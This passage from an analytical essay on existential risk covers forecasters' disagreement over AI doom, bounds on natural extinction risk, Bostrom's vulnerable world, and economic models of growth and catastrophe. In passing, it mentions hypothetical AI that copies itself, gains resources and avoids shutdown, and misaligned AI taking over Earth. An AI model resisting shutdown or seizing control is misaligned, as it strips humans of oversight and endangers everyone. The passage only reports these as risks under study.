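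Gowers had also avoided the subject because he feared what he might conclude. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to act. He has now joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, but says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

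If people disagree because they haven't heard the replies to their arguments, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

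Both the sceptics and the worried group forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, so there was no sign of Cowen's effect, in which talking about doom makes it seem more likely. But three of the six said they had lowered theirs because of the growing political response to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

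Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. The one exception was the worried group's argument that survival would require many things to go right, which the sceptics left out of their summaries.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For a few of these, the table shows the median p(doom) each group said it would have after learning the answer.

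| Event | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Worried, if it happens | Worried, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |
| US growth averages more than 4% a year | 0.10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 17% |
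| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32% |

All of these questions were about what would happen by 2030. The answer to the one about self-copying AI would narrow the gap between the groups the most, but on average by only about 1 percentage point out of roughly 20. A finding that AI could copy itself would raise the sceptics' median estimate about tenfold, to 1%, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

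That is partly arithmetic. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because $10\% \times 1\%$ is already 0.1%. If people could name a likely event that would raise their estimate a lot, they should have raised it already.

Economists and AI optimists have argued for years over whether bottlenecks will stop AI from speeding up growth, but the median sceptic and the median member of the worried group both thought that growth above 4% this decade wouldn't change the risk at all. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group only 10%. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the participants had indicated that this sort of success should hardly affect their p(doom)s.

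The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. For the worried group, the best question about the years to 2030 was whether leading alignment researchers would change theirs. It is sensible to take notice when people you trust learn something, so this isn't necessarily herd behaviour. But if each group waits for its own experts to change their minds, debate with the other side won't achieve much.

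Rosenberg and colleagues found deeper differences too. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that humans, as a more intelligent species, had driven many other large animals to extinction. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that worried people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and suspected safety researchers of bias because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

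The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do severe harm in that time was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population to misaligned AI, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. This category is much broader than existential catastrophe, which explains some of the agreement. The groups still disagreed about timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

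The sceptics weren't especially relaxed about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who expect to have four centuries to prepare can reasonably put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 very low and still think the problem is serious.

The study was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so people with less extreme views might have moved more.

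### How good were the tournament's forecasters?

We can't score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but we can now score some of the short-run forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Participants predicted when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school pupils. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert 2030. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

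When the institute scored the questions settled by mid-2025, it found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust anyone's extinction estimates, it should be those of forecasting experts, because trained forecasters have tended to beat specialists in other fields. The tournament's results on AI progress don't support that reasoning.

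The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If we had first thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress, this one result would raise the probability that the experts are the better guide to nearly 80%. It is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did.

It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill us. Both groups thought humanity would almost certainly survive until now, so our survival can't help us choose between them. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy and how much long-run risk they saw. The groups still disagreed about extinction when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070.

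Superforecasters also earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions. In one large forecasting project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will be settled in 2030, which will give a better idea of who understands AI progress. But both groups in that study already gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, and their p(doom)s still differed by a factor of more than 150.

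## Can technological progress itself lead to extinction in the long run?

The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 study disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. Over a thousand years, AI is only one of many inventions that could cause human extinction, so we need to ask whether technological progress in general makes extinction more or less likely. To answer that, we first need to know how dangerous the world would be without modern technology.

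### Natural extinction risk

More than 99% of the species that have ever existed are extinct, so humans can't take survival for granted. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how likely humans are to go extinct from natural causes. They used the length of time humans have already survived to estimate how high the total risk could be. They chose this method over adding up the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and so on because any such list might leave something out.

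The same reasoning used for the 81 years since 1945 also applies to the fossil record, which shows that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too.

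| Counting from | Years survived | Annual risk is almost certainly below | Annual risk is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, older estimate | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, newer fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 22,800 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

An annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is only about 0.01% a century. But counting the whole genus is debatable, because several of its species, including the Neanderthals, have died out.

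Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether observer selection (only survivors can examine their own past) makes this record look better than it should. Suppose species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years and usually needed a million years to develop science. A few would develop it in time by luck, but nearly all of those would find that they had existed for only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore good evidence of a low risk. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would be useless only if science always took about the same very long time to develop, say 195,000 years, which the researchers find implausible.

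These limits apply only to dangers that are no worse now than they were for our ancestors. They don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and even a natural disease can spread faster now that people fly.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of that study, concluded in *The precipice* that nearly all the present danger is man-made. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and 1 in 6 from all causes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the figures behind that total.

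| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

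AI is the largest risk, but the others still add up to about 9%. Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that much precision surprising. About a third of the total comes from unforeseen dangers and the mixed category that includes nanotechnology, and there is hardly any evidence to check for either.

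The conclusion that man-made risks are much larger than natural ones doesn't depend on Ord's exact figures, though. If his estimates of man-made risks were all three times too high, the correct total would still be about 6%, or roughly 600 times the natural risk. Even the median superforecaster in 2022 gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, which is 38 times Ord's figure for all natural risks combined.

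In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had not clearly risen or fallen. Climate risk fell partly because governments and companies had taken action that made the worst emissions scenario unrealistic. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the world would probably warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, from 1.5 to 4.5°C down to 2.5 to 4°C. Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the last American–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in February 2026. Still, Ord knew of no scientific explanation of how a war with the existing arsenals would kill everyone.

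### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Ord estimates the risk over one century, while Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what happens if people keep inventing things. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

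Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban research into nuclear physics, but somebody would leak or rediscover the secret. They could confiscate glass, but pieces of it would remain for decades. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

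Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly how the world works now, police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors. Countries can't reliably cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

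Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring disaster:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain strong reasons to cause mass destruction | Missile submarines become easy to track, so the side that strikes first can win a nuclear war |
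| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm | Greenhouse gases warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

The worry about hidden dangers has some basis in history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists calculated that it wouldn't, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But in 1954 a new American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

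### Surveillance and world government

Stopping all invention would prevent a black ball, but Bostrom considers that unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Making people less destructive wouldn't help much. He estimates that halving the number of people who would happily destroy civilization would reduce the type 1 risk by only 5% to 10%.

This is because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if there were enough before and too few afterwards. The chance of that is about $\log_{10} 2 / 4$, or 7.5%.

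That leaves two general solutions, extremely effective policing and some form of global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP.

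The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,300 people worldwide, would destroy whatever they could, and all of them had the means. If police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would succeed. If each destroyed a city, civilization could survive. But if the weapon were a virus that needed only one release, police would need a 99.992% chance of stopping each person to have an even chance of stopping them all.

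Policing can't stop governments themselves from starting a war, so Bostrom thinks the world would also need an institution that could make states cooperate. He doubts that governments would create one in time. People understood the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous biological discovery could spread online within days, too fast for anyone to build a surveillance system in response, so he suggests that governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused.

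Bostrom admits that surveillance could help a dictator crush every rebellion, and a bad ideology that captured a world government might be impossible to replace. Constant monitoring might also embitter people and make more of them want to destroy things. He claims only that the chance of a black ball is an overlooked reason in favour of surveillance and world government, not that their benefits outweigh their harms.

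Suppose there is a 5% chance that a black ball devastates civilization this century, and that worldwide surveillance would halve this risk but bring a 3% chance of permanent tyranny. Surveillance would raise the total risk from 5% to about 5.5%. The trade is even worse than this increase implies, because Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Civilization might recover from either, but not, by definition, from permanent tyranny.

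The other main objection is that nobody has shown the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls whether it does an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His main examples are ways the world might have been more dangerous than it is. They are a fair reason to worry, since nobody in 1930 could have known that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. But Bostrom also says that humanity has "just been lucky" so far, which is true only if there was a substantial chance of drawing a black ball.

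The hypothesis is also almost impossible to refute. A thousand safe inventions wouldn't disprove it, because the next one might be catastrophic. Some inventions also protect against others, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. Bostrom allows for this by saying that discovering a weapon can open a vulnerability and discovering a defence can close it, so much depends on which people discover first.

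### Is stagnation more dangerous?

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of the opposite view, that progress is our main protection. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit how much we can learn. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker approvingly quotes Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems that people must solve.

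Deutsch therefore thinks halting progress is dangerous. The title of an interview with him by von Bredow and Grolle, *Ignoring the Possibility of Progress Is a Sure Method of Destroying Ourselves*, sums up his position. Our knowledge surely has dangerous gaps, as every earlier society's did, so a cautious person should want to fill them as fast as possible.

He is right about the very long run. Even with Ord's low figure for natural risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving natural dangers for a million years. Improving those odds would take inventions, such as a way to deflect asteroids, so natural dangers are a good reason to make progress eventually. But they are hardly a reason to hurry, because at the same rate a pause of 1,000 years would carry only about a 0.1% risk of natural extinction.

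Man-made dangers are a better reason to continue technological progress. If people stopped inventing things today, they would still have nuclear weapons and know how to modify viruses, but they would never get the better vaccines that might protect them.

Deutsch's principle doesn't guarantee that we will solve a problem before it kills us. If someone discovered next year how to make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a defence that arrived in 2090 would be too late. People may also fail to use the knowledge they have. The summary of a 2015 debate between Deutsch and the astrophysicist Martin Rees, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, describes Rees as optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Deutsch could reply that knowing how to govern well is also knowledge, but we can't be sure we will acquire it in time.

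Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a more practical case that safety is a product of progress. Smoke detectors, clean water and air traffic control are inventions, as are the organisations that run them. On this view, a society that wants to be safer should put more effort into inventing safety, as it does with speed or comfort. Crawford debated these ideas with Clara Collier in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*. Collier pointed out that Crawford's movement and effective altruism, whose members often worry about existential risk, share an interest in how people can steer technological progress.

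Steering technological progress is difficult because the same invention can be both a safeguard and a threat. Deutsch regards geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, as essential, and Crawford would like humanity to be able to control the Earth's temperature. But Bostrom warns against any form of geoengineering that would let one person drastically change everybody's climate.

### Can we choose defensive technology?

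Bostrom proposes steering technological progress by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, it helps to develop protections first, such as a vaccine before someone engineers the virus.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The emphasis on decentralization is his answer to Bostrom. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin cites the freedom tag as an example of extreme central control and objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He notes that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge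 that the disease was airborne. Ord says credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, so the first example may be wrong.

Buterin illustrates how defence could work by imagining a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry cheap devices that detect the virus. About 60% of people wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears within two months, without compulsory lockdowns.

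The numbers are plausible in principle. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people then avoid infecting anyone, the average falls to 0.6. Each generation of infections is then smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out.

Ord is also enthusiastic about clean air, and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, for example, to spot a new disease early. Both would work against viruses that nobody has seen before, and cleaner air would also prevent ordinary colds and flu. Most importantly, he thinks research on these technologies helps defenders far more than attackers.

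Some defensive technologies are much less clearly beneficial. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ord thinks misuse of the system could be a greater danger than the asteroids themselves, because large impacts are so rare. There may also be weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, against which no good defence is possible. Bostrom says favouring protective technology isn't enough if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

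Buterin concedes that defence might also take too long. The criticism he found most convincing came from people who expect superintelligent AI within about six years, which would leave little time to build these protections. If he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. This is much milder than a freedom tag, but it is still global control, so Buterin and Bostrom differ less in practice than their principles suggest.

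### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is high today also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it becomes much safer, reaching a state Ord calls existential security.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a fall is likely. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on it. He starts with a simple model in which each century of human life has the value $v$ and the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The expected value of the future is then

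$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the extinction risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks unchanged. If $r$ is 20%, the chance of surviving the century rises by 2 percentage points. The future after this century is worth five centuries, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If $r$ is 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but the future after this century is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. A higher risk doesn't make the effort more valuable, because it also means that humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

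The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The table shows the value of the same effort, in centuries of human life, if the risk starts at 20% a century and then falls.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

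Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

This argument is about how much the distant future should count, so it doesn't make extinction less likely or less terrible for the people alive when it happens. Thorstad accepts that the benefit to people alive today may be enough to justify some precautions. His *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) also criticizes calculations that ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers humanity would still face after escaping one. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years, the total risk would have to average less than 0.007% a century, which is below even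 Ord's estimate of natural risk alone.

### Why would the danger pass?

The usual explanation for why extinction risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that it will grow more patient, prudent and united, and that new norms, treaties and institutions will keep the risk low. Thorstad replies that this explanation lacks detail. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people already suffers 5% of the harm from a catastrophe, so uniting the world would make prevention at most twenty times as important to its government, whereas a fall in risk from 20% a century to 0.1% is a two-hundredfold reduction.

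The comparison is a little unfair, because a government that cares twenty times as much might reduce the risk more than twentyfold. But recent experience is discouraging. Ord expected COVID-19 to cause at least a temporary panic about future pandemics, but he found British spending on biological defence disappointing and American spending even worse.

Another explanation is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as some have done to reduce pollution. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that new technology causes most of the danger and that governments may not spend the money wisely.

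Sagan hoped that people would become safer by settling other planets. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit both Earth and Mars at about the same time, so settling Mars would greatly reduce natural risk. But on Ord's figures, natural risk is less than a thousandth of the total. A spaceship could carry an engineered virus to Mars, and a misaligned AI that had taken over the Earth could presumably take over a small colony too. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, since even light takes years to reach them, but building them would take many thousands of years.

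*High risk, low reward* doesn't address the important possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils by managing all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote and says the topic is too large for the paper. That is understandable, but it leaves him without an answer to people who expect AI to settle humanity's future one way or the other this century. An AI that could prevent every other catastrophe would need much the same powers as Bostrom's world government, and would be at least as dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

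Thorstad's criticism is also weaker for someone who is unsure whether the danger will pass. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the risk will stay high for two centuries and then fall to 0.01% a century, and a 90% chance that it will never fall. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life, nearly all because of the 10% chance. To reject that conclusion, they would have to think a safe future is extremely unlikely, or refuse to let a small chance of an enormous future outweigh everything else.

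## Does faster economic growth raise or lower total risk?

The best economic reason to expect the danger to pass is that people buy more safety as they get richer. Economists have built this idea into models of growth and extinction. In the best-known one, slower growth can make extinction more likely even if nearly every new technology is dangerous. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on assumptions that fit some dangers much better than others.

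### Why richer people buy more safety

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) studied economic growth when some technologies save lives and others threaten them. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption, such as a third car, but another year of life is worth at least as much to them. Under standard assumptions, the value of life may therefore rise faster than consumption. Society should then put more of its effort into safety, even if that keeps growth well below the fastest possible rate. In some cases, the best rate of growth falls to zero.

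The usual utility function in these models is

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is a person's yearly consumption, $\gamma$ is risk aversion, and $\bar u$ is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Dividing by $u'(c)\,c$ gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \bar u\,c^{\gamma-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

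Suppose $\gamma$ is 2 and a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption. If consumption doubles, the multiple rises to nine, and if it doubles again, to 19. People who are four times as rich should therefore be willing to pay 19 times as much for the same cut in their risk of dying.

Actual spending fits this pattern. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) notes that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of that money protects the people who spend it, or at least their own country. Preventing extinction helps everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

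### A model in which risk rises and then falls

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extended Jones's work from individual deaths to the end of civilization. The hazard rate in year $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $C_t$ is the world's total consumption and $H_t$ is its total supply of safety, which includes everything from laboratory equipment to nuclear treaties. The constant $\bar\delta$ sets the overall level of risk. A 1% increase in consumption raises the hazard rate by about $\epsilon$ percent, and a 1% increase in safety lowers it by about $\beta$ percent.

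If consumption and safety both double, the risk changes by a factor of $2^{\epsilon-\beta}$. When $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, growth makes the world safer without anyone changing their priorities. When $\epsilon$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 1, the doubling raises the risk by 15%, so people have to shift towards safety to keep the risk from rising. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\beta$ and research yields less and less, no shift can prevent an eventual catastrophe. Aschenbrenner calls $\epsilon-\beta$ the "fragility of the world".

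A later version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, is simpler and ties the danger to technology instead of consumption:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha} x_t^{\beta}, \qquad C_t = A_t x_t$$

$A_t$ is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume, and $x_t$ is the fraction it does consume. People give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and $\beta$ now measures how strongly the risk responds to $x_t$.

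The model requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$, so that people can make the world safer by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same fraction as before, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead halve the fraction, their consumption stays the same and the hazard rate falls to half its original level.

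In the model, a planner maximises expected utility by choosing $x_t$, which determines how much consumption people give up to reduce risk. At first people are poor, so giving up consumption hurts, and the future they would protect is worth little to them. They consume everything, and the risk grows with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they start giving up some consumption and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some see the same pattern in pollution.

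The curve appears at any discount rate, so it doesn't depend on the planner having special concern for distant generations. But $\gamma$ has to be above 1 for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. At exactly 1, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow because the yearly risks still add up to infinity.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that starts in 1949, with technology growing at 2% a year and $\gamma$ at 1.5. In the simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% in 25 years, and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on.

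With these numbers, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and over nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Two centuries after the peak, people are giving up more than 90% of what they could consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make a clear graph, so the simulation is not a forecast. But it shows that a time of perils could last for many centuries and that ending it could be extremely expensive.

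### Why going faster could be safer

Suppose humanity has to pass through three stages of technology before its existential risk falls to practically zero. At the normal pace, it spends 50 years in the present stage, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then 50 years at 0.3%, then 100 years at 0.1%. The table shows the chance of surviving if people keep to this pace, double it, pause for a century first, or stop for good.

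| Pace | Survive 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| Twice as fast | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| 100-year pause, then normal | 95% | 67% | 67% |
| Permanent stop | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

Doubling the pace of progress makes the next 50 years more dangerous, because people reach the riskiest stage sooner. It still improves their overall chances of survival, because they spend half as long in every stage. Stopping progress is nearly always fatal eventually, even if it looks safe over a lifetime, because the same is true of any constant hazard rate above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, somebody would presumably start a war.

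In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead overnight raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the hazard rate by a tenth in every year would raise it by about 2.9 points. People who want humanity to survive might therefore do better to work on safety directly than to speed up everything.

All this assumes that a safe stage exists. If the risk never falls towards zero, extinction is certain at any speed, and going faster may only bring it closer. For example, at a permanent hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, but if it rushed to a permanent rate of 0.3%, it would last little more than 333.

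### What if safety doesn't keep up?

The argument for faster growth also assumes that whatever makes people safe speeds up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard rate is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology at time $t$. If technology stays at its starting level of 1, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows with the square root of $1+t$, the chance falls to 14%, and if it grows in proportion to $1+t$ or faster, the chance is zero. Treaties and trust between governments may well develop this way, since faster growth doesn't obviously help rivals make peace proportionally faster.

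A more basic problem is that the planner in the model has no rivals. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may be just as afraid when they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal.

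Companies racing to build AI have a similar problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each company more resources always brings general AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of doom when it arrives. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on how the resources change the companies' incentives to choose speed over safety.

Clancy is more hopeful, because scientists respond quickly once a danger is obvious. About 5% of new scientific papers published after May 2020 were related to COVID-19, and the number of clinical trials was large even for such a deadly disease. This is good evidence that rich societies can react to a disaster they survive, but weaker evidence that they will prepare for one that hasn't happened.

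### Risk per year and risk per invention

So far the danger has come from living with a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals pose this kind of danger because every year brings another chance of war. *State vs. step risk*, a short encyclopedia entry that credits the distinction to Bostrom, calls this a state risk and contrasts it with a step risk, which comes from moving to a new state. The risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere was a step risk, because it ended once the test was over.

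The speed of growth doesn't change a simple step risk. Suppose people have 100 dangerous inventions still to make, and each has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. They have a 90% chance of surviving all 100, whether they take 50 years or 500. If they stop for good after 20, the chance rises to 98%, so stagnation is the best choice here, although it was the worst in the previous example. Jones's 2016 article included a model of this kind, known as "Russian roulette", in which a society that is risk-averse enough eventually stops inventing.

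Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover both kinds of risk by adding the speed of progress, $\dot A_t$, to the hazard function:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\alpha} \dot A_t^{\,\zeta} x_t^{\beta}$$

If $\zeta$ is zero, only the level of technology matters. Otherwise, with $x_t$ fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the time to reach the next level, so the total risk along the way changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$. The total is unchanged if $\zeta$ is 1, falls by 29% if $\zeta$ is 0.5, and rises by 41% if $\zeta$ is 1.5. A value above 1 makes sense if regulators can't keep up, or if people have too little time to learn from one invention before the next arrives.

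Faster growth looks safer again when policy responds well. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1.5, a brief acceleration lowers total risk for any $\zeta$ below 5. However, that limit applies only once people have begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still 25 years away. Until then the limit is 1. The limit of 5 also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses does that, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

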